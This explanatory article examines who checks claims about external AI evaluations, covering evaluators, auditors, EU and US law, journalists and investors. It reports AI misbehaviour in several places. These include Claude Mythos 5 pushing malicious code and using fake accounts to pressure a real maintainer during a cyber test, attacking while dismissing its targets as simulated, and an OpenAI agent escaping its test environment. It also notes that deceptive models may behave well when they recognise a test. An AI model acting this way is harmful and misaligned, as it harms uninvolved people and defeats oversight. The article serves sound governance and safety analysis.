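# Who checks claims about how an AI model behaved in an external evaluation

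## What an external evaluation claim is and who is involved

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model conducted partly or entirely by people outside the company that built it. The company is the developer, and the outside organisation or person running the test is the evaluator. Developers, evaluators and journalists all make claims about such tests, for example that a model broke into a simulated network or attacked someone who was not part of the test.

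No single body checks these claims by default. Several parties share the work, each with only some of the evidence. The developer has the model and usually sets the terms of access. The evaluator has the transcripts, the records of individual runs. An auditor or a second evaluator may see some of both if the developer allows it. Reporters and their readers mostly have a summary. Companies work with outside evaluators voluntarily, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), but some legal duties are coming. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028.

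### From the test to the headline

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model developed by Anthropic. By late October, a headline about the case had appeared that began "AI Showed No Mercy".

An external evaluation starts with access to the model. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5 to prevent misuse. Testing without safeguards is a common way to find out what a model could do at its worst. OpenAI, for example, has let cybersecurity and biosecurity testers try its models both with and without safety mitigations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But readers can easily mistake a result from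 a model without safeguards for a result about the product that customers use. A developer can also decide that there will be no test, which leaves no claim to check. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

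AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, as AISI (2026) described it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. That rate, about 21%, applies only to one task with one set of tools and permissions. Without internet access, the model might have reasoned the same way and never reached a real person.

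Next somebody writes a report. AISI published an incident report on 4 August and a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October. For the investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated replications of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

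Evaluators do not always control what they publish. OpenAI requires outside assessors to submit their work for written approval, and its contract excerpts classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR, a non-profit evaluator, wrote private reports for the four companies in its first Frontier Risk Report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used, according to the METR text quoted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A developer with a redaction right (a contractual power to remove material) may remove an unfavourable finding, or only the detail a reader would need to check a favourable one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Opus 4.6 is better than most on this point because METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four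 criteria.

The developer then summarises the work, usually in a system card, the document released with a model. OpenAI includes summaries of outside assessments in its cards, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 covers METR's findings in subsection 2.3.6, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These summaries are short, and the developer chooses what goes in them. For the July incident, Anthropic wrote a separate post, published on the same day as AISI's investigation so that readers could compare the two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic also wrote that the actions "impacted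 real people and organizations", while AISI wrote that they caused no real-world harm. Both statements can be true, but reporters who have read only one account will describe the incident differently depending on which one they read.

The press is the last party involved. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) continues with "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". That part seems to rest much more on the later replications, in which researchers put the question to the model, than on the original incident. Someone who reads only the headline will probably picture a single event in which the model received a warning and carried on. They won't learn that the safeguards were off, that 34 of the 43 runs had no such incident, or that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Calling the headline false would be too harsh,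 because Järviniemi and colleagues did observe attacks of roughly this kind, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But nobody could check the claim in the form that reached the public.

### Capability claims and behaviour claims

The Mythos 5 story concerns what a model did. Many claims concern what a model can do, and these need different evidence.

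A capability claim is a statement that a model can do something under stated conditions. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Shah quoted these figures in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The Decoder reported the same result under the headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The headline is accurate, but "all" refers to only two simulations, and the model failed Cooling Tower in 7 of 10 attempts.

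A few genuine successes are strong evidence that a model can do something. Failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the evaluator may not have drawn out the model's best performance. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and it takes time that evaluators often lack. METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. A claim that left out "at least", the interval and "early version" would make the 16 hours look like a precise measurement of the finished model.

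A behaviour claim is a statement that a model did something in particular runs, whether or not it tends to. One transcript can be enough to establish it. Finding out whether the model tends to do the thing, which researchers call propensity, takes many runs in varied settings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure propensity directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell a test from real use. This matters because a deceptive model that recognises a test may appear harmless in it and behave differently once in use, as Apollo Research (2026) has warned. So a report that a model behaved well under test is generally harder to rely on than a report that it behaved badly.

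These claims are easy to confuse. "Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project" is a behaviour claim, and the transcript is enough to settle it. "Mythos 5 can carry out a supply-chain attack" (an attack through software that other people rely on) is a capability claim, and the incident only partly supports it because AISI describes an attempt. "Mythos 5 is an aggressive model" is a propensity claim, and checking it would require all 43 runs, the replications and some comparison with other models.

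### Evaluation, verification and audit

Evaluation, verification and audit are different activities, though people often use the words loosely. Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and recording what happens. Verifying an existing claim means checking whether the evidence supports it. Auditing a developer means using non-public information to check its claims and practices against a standard.

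AISI's 43 runs were an evaluation, whereas METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of verification. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument for its conclusion about risk and decided that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had problems with sample size and framing and so provided little evidence about the overall risk. For this work, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

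Auditing is the most demanding of the three. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as work in which outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check what a developer says about safety and security, and assess whether the way it builds and runs its systems meets the standards that apply. They say very little current work meets this definition. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. They also want auditors to look at a company's practices as a whole, including how it uses models internally, which a test of one model cannot cover.

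### The outside testers

METR is one non-profit evaluator. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). AISI is a government institute that the UK established in 2023. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Contracted red-teamers are specialists a developer hires to make a system fail or misbehave. The security company Irregular, which assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, does this kind of work. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. In its contract excerpts, OpenAI calls the tester the "Supplier".

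Bounty hunters are members of the public or invited specialists who earn money for each flaw they report under a programme's rules. OpenAI's biology bug bounty offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. Academics mostly test publicly available models. Stanford University's HELM project, for example, runs many companies' models through the same benchmarks. Academics' independence is easier to defend than a contractor's, but they rarely see a model before release or without its safeguards.

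Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for a time, do not fit neatly into any one of these categories. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organization is sending six people for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Embedding is meant partly to let outsiders test models earlier. Until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*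 (2026) reports that critics who spoke to NPR thought the access too narrow, and that the assessors will publish only after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

### What the testers are there to do

A reader can know who the tester was without knowing what job the tester had. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

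Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, typically choosing results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may instead review the methodology, asking for instance whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A third option is to follow the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, roughly as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Each method misses some problems. Someone who reviews only the design of a test will miss mistakes in the code that ran it, and someone who reviews documents sees how the designers intended the system to work, which may differ from how it actually works.

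The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses. This includes adversarial testing, where the assessor attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. Two parties reaching the same result with different methods is better evidence than the same test run twice, since a rerun can repeat a flaw in the test's design.

Supplementation adds expertise or capacity to the developer's own testing. OpenAI's panels of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios on a model and scored how much it would help a novice, are mostly an example of this. Such work can be very useful, but the experts help produce the developer's assessment and do not check it afterwards. If a system card says "external experts assessed the model", it could mean any of the three functions.

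The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and its report describes their practices without setting a standard. The report recommends that assessors get only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues ask for much more. The three functions are still useful for sorting claims, however much access assessors should get.

### The five roles in ISAE 3000

Accountants have long had a similar task, telling outsiders whether a company's statements about itself are reliable. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for subjects other than past financial results, separates five roles. The table applies them to AISI's test of Mythos 5 and to an earlier case at OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it for misuse to estimate the worst they could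 do, then invited outside assessors to review the company's methods and results.

| Role in ISAE 3000 | What the party does | Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | AISI's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | OpenAI | Anthropic, for the model |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against criteria | OpenAI | AISI |
| Engaging party | Engages the practitioner | OpenAI | No separate party |
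| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives an independent conclusion | The outside assessors, approximately | AISI, if anyone |
| Intended users | Rely on the practitioner's report | OpenAI and readers of its published papers | Governments, developers and the public |

The word "evaluator" can cause confusion because in ISAE 3000 it means whoever does the measuring, which can be the developer itself, while in AI it normally means the outside tester.

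The IAASB standard does not forbid one organisation from holding several roles. OpenAI held four in the gpt-oss review, though it shared the role of intended user with its readers. IAASB calls the work an attestation engagement when one party measures and a separate practitioner checks the result, and it notes that the responsible party is often also the measurer. If the practitioner also does the measuring, the work is a direct engagement, which is the nearest match for AISI's test. IAASB requires at least three separate parties: a practitioner, a responsible party and intended users. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one, so a report that only the developer reads would not normally qualify.

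Neither case in the table is a full assurance engagement, so the table should be read as an analogy. IAASB also requires ethical rules, quality control within the practitioner's firm, and suitable criteria to measure against. The criteria are the hard part for AI. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that an auditor cannot audit the statement "the system is fair" but can check a system against a stated tolerance for differences between groups. Brown also concedes that nobody has settled how many outputs are a sufficient sample when a system's behaviour varies from run to run. Brown writes for an audit firm, BABL AI, and so has a stake in extending the accountants' framework to AI, but raises these difficulties with it anyway. IAASB tells practitioners whose work falls short of assurance to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately.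 METR does not present itself as working under the standard, but it calls its assessments of Anthropic's reports "reviews", so a reader with an accounting background could take the word to mean more than METR intends.

The roles are most useful for seeing which one is unfilled. After the July incident, Anthropic described AISI's investigation as independent, and AISI wrote that Anthropic had independently performed its own. The two were independent of each other, but Anthropic had built the model and AISI had left the internet connection on. Each was therefore a responsible party for part of what went wrong, and neither could serve as the practitioner for the whole incident.

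## Who has a duty to check the claim

Hardly anyone has a legal duty to check a public claim about an external evaluation. Current laws mostly require the developer to test its model, disclose some facts about the testing and avoid misleading people. Regulators may check what a developer tells them but usually don't have to. Evaluators, government institutes, journalists and customers check when they want to or when a contract requires it.

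### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks they find. Kahn (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the Act does not explicitly call for audits of how companies run their evaluations. A voluntary code of practice sets out the duties in more detail, and companies can follow it as a way of complying. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

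The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, which requires, among other things, that the new model score essentially no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second applies if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The "similarly safe" exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, since companies release those because they are more capable. The failed-search exception looks easier to apply too loosely, although the developer has to justify its use to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

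The AI Office also receives a Model Report, normally by the day of release and without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report would be very useful for checking a claim because it describes how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities, and what access outside evaluators had. It also includes the outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are far too few to confirm a success rate, but they may be enough to show that a test was broken or that the scoring made no sense. The developer can send the report and samples through a private channel, so the public may never see them.

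Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This stops a developer from training its model on the test or watching the results come in. But a developer that keeps the promise may be unable to use its own logs to check an evaluator's claim.

The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and requires outsiders to conduct their own, but it does not require anyone to repeat the developer's tests and check whether the results match.

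### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve any, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so in its report.

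SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The ban would probably cover a false claim that outside testers found no serious help with biological weapons, but it would not cover a false claim that they ranked the model first at writing software unless someone could connect that claim to a catastrophe.

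Only California's attorney general can enforce these provisions, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The provision on redactions may be more useful for checking. A developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years so that investigators can go back to it.

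New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and like that law it relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

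The Illinois law mentioned earlier goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also favour mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. State laws may not last, however. Kahn reported in January 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order meant to crack down on states that regulate AI. At the time, the US had no federal AI regulation to replace state laws.

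### General laws against misleading statements

Older laws cover claims that the AI laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much support.

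The FTC requires advertisers to have the evidence they say they have, a rule that fits claims about external evaluations rather well. A developer that advertises "independent testers found our model 95% accurate" needs an independent test that found this. The FTC has enforced the rule against AI companies. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. That case involved a capability claim about a small company's product. A system card is harder to classify, because its readers are mostly specialists and it is only partly advertising. An FTC case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys, so the first misleading claim may cost a company little.

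Securities law protects investors rather than consumers. In the US, a company that makes an untrue statement of material fact when selling shares can face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and lawsuits from shareholders, who generally have to show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Neither case involved a frontier model or an external evaluation.

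Securities law matters more to frontier developers now that Anthropic has gone public. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). If a company's offering documents contain a material false statement, investors can sue the company without proving intent. The banks that underwrite the offering can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated reasonably. Underwriters may therefore have a stronger legal reason than any other outsider to check a developer's claims about its test results, at least where those results appear in the documents and would matter to an investor.

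### What companies have promised

Some developers have promised more than the law requires. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. He proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators so that others could verify a slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Under these terms, Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

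The critics Krywko interviewed object to both the embedding and the redactions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and thinks companies will decide redactions on political and commercial grounds. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to give auditors that access without putting them near the staff, which creates the risk he warns about, though rotating the evaluators might reduce it.

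In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The models tended to answer apparent AI company employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who works through the company's own systems could appear to be an employee, and so see slightly better behaviour than a member of the public would.

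Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, are more cautious than Amodei's essay. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have third parties evaluate dangerous capabilities if it judged that a deployment warranted this and if suitable tests were available and feasible. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it may use external evaluators where it needs an additional signal. Neither company promised in these documents to have outsiders repeat its own tests. The industry's joint position is similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that the forum's members follow "where appropriate".

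Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own published framework, or for making misleading statements about whether it follows it. The attorney general can therefore enforce a promise about outside evaluators if it is in the framework, but probably not if it is only in a chief executive's essay. Investors or consumers might be able to take legal action over the essay if the promise turned out to be false. The risk of penalties gives companies a reason to keep the wording of their frameworks vague.

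### The evaluator

An evaluator's duties come mostly from its contract. The EU code is addressed to the developer and affects evaluators by limiting whom the developer can appoint. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience of model evaluation, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. They do not have to correct a developer who misquotes them, and a confidentiality clause may stop them from doing so. Under the code, however, the developer can arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, instead of describing this itself.

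The AI Office is trying to set firmer requirements for external evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the draft, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal received positive feedback and some concerns, and the office says its views may change. For now, a developer can call an evaluator "independent" without an official score to support that description.

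Outside evaluators can usually check their own part of a claim well, because they hold the transcripts and know what they asked the model to do. They are much less able to check the developer's part, such as whether the released model is the one they tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal, so for most results in a system card there is no outside evaluator to ask.

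### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body described here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from providers. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act, after consulting the board of member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

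The European Commission can demand much more access than most evaluators get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows it to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to every level that the provider's employees have and possibly beyond. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. The provider must also make sure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation.

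Under the same rules, before appointing an expert, the Commission must take into account shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify the expert. The field is small, and several of the best-known evaluators work regularly with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. Providers can object to an expert by submitting reasons.

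The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses access, or that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely on the face of it. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing.

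A developer therefore risks a very large fine just for exaggerating an outside test result in answer to a formal request from the Commission. If it exaggerated the same result in a blog post, the Commission would have to show that this broke some other part of the Act.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews reporting in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*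 (2026) presents the cases as the first test of how the rules work in practice.

The requests go beyond the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in a speech in October that they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but she did not name the companies. The European Commission named them in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and explained that the panel had contributed questions. The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

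On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, and the steps it had described publicly did not include testing a model itself or imposing a fine. A headline that the EU "is investigating" the two companies is therefore fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but not if it is taken to mean formal proceedings.

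The inquiries could fail on a point of law. Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents because they happened during testing. Their argument has some merit, because the Act's drafters meant to protect this kind of work. The recital that explains the exclusion, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that the Act should not undermine research and development.

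One reply is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg. Another is that the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on the market or into service, so it would matter whether the models concerned were already on sale or in regular use inside the companies. This reply seems the most promising, but it depends on facts about each model that the companies know best. A third is that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. That is weaker than it looks, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a simulation is not taking part in one.

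This matters for external evaluations because many of them also take place before release. If the lawyers are right, the exemption may leave the Commission little authority over how a developer and an evaluator conduct a pre-release test. The Commission would probably still have authority over what the developer later reports about that test, because once the model is on the market, the developer has to show that it assessed the risks, and a signatory's Model Report must set out the results.

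It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to check those accounts. In 2025 the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement continued into October 2026. In November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself, as Uuk reports.

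### Government testing institutes

AISI can test a model that a developer gives it, but it has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU code noted in 2025. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and a developer that declines, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, faces no penalty. In return for lacking these powers, AISI has had access to unreleased models and, as in the Mythos 5 test, to versions without safeguards. Because this access depends on goodwill, AISI also has some reason to be careful about contradicting developers in public, though its reports on Mythos 5 suggest that it does not always hold back.

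In its early days, the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not think tests like its own could certify a model as safe. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Nobody knew how to tell whether a test had drawn out everything a model could do, and automated tests do not mirror real use. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Methods have improved since, but both difficulties remain.

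AISI still listed benefits of outside testing, including independent verification of companies' claims about capabilities and safety. A reader who sees "tested by AISI" should therefore take it as evidence about particular questions. The reader should also find out how much testing there was, since the phrase could describe any of the three tiers AISI planned at that time. The lightest tier consisted of automated tests and took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The heaviest brought in experts for full red-teaming and could take several weeks.

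### Journalists

Journalists have a professional duty to be accurate but, in most places, no specific legal duty to verify a test result. Members of the UK press regulator IPSO accept a code that requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information. Companies can sue for defamation, but in the US a well-known company would usually have to prove that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Nobody can sue for defamation over a story that makes a model look too good.

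A journalist can ask the developer and the evaluator for their accounts, and tell readers how far the checking went. Constantin's article on the EU inquiries is a decent example. It relies on Euronews for its central claim and discloses that its publisher, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. Many articles about AI tests rely on other articles in this way without disclosing it.

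### Buyers and investors

Customers have no duty to check either, but they have the most direct way of making someone else do it. A large company can refuse to buy a model until the developer shows it an independent audit, and an insurer can make an audit a condition of cover. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. He expects both kinds of pressure, and told Kahn that insurers were moving quickly. AVERI has an interest in this, because one of its donors is an insurance company that specialises in AI. Small customers and members of the public don't have this bargaining power and mostly see only what the developer publishes.

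In the EU, the AI Act also lets businesses that build products on someone else's model lodge a complaint about the model's provider. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant give its views before closing the case. This may be the closest thing to a formal right to have a claim investigated, although the Commission still decides whether to open proceedings.

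Investors can demand audits before they invest, and can sue afterwards if a misleading statement cost them money. Kahn reports the argument that once AI companies list their shares, they could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if they had not employed auditors, something went wrong and the share price fell. That seems plausible if the company has told investors that its testing was thorough, but less so as a general rule, since securities law punishes misleading statements and not the mere absence of an audit. Lawsuits also come too late for anyone who needs to know now whether a claim is true.

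### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A check is worth less if it has no consequences. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined what consequences checks have in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

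For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

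The 86% probably overstates the share of risks that companies ignored, because this definition counts a fix as no response if the developer made it quietly or didn't credit the outsider. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The paper concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways others can verify. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues discussed earlier, so he has taken a side in the debate over audits. The figures are still important for anyone checking a claim, because when a developer states that it has fixed a problem found by outsiders, there will often be no public record that connects the fix to the finding.

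### The case for mandatory audits

Brundage's main argument for audits is that companies currently "write their own rules". Nobody forces them to work with outside experts or to report results to a common standard, so the public has to trust what they publish. By contrast, he notes, independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries to make sure they don't catch fire. The findings in the Belfer Center paper strengthen his case, and the paper also recommends formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up, modelled on oversight in sectors such as food, drugs and finance.

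The comparison with vacuum cleaners has the weakness AISI identified. Engineers know what makes a battery catch fire and have agreed tests for it, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Krywko notes that there is no standard for a rigorous audit either. If a law required auditors to certify models as safe, the certificates could mean very little, and companies would advertise them. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with those skills can earn far more at the companies they would be auditing.

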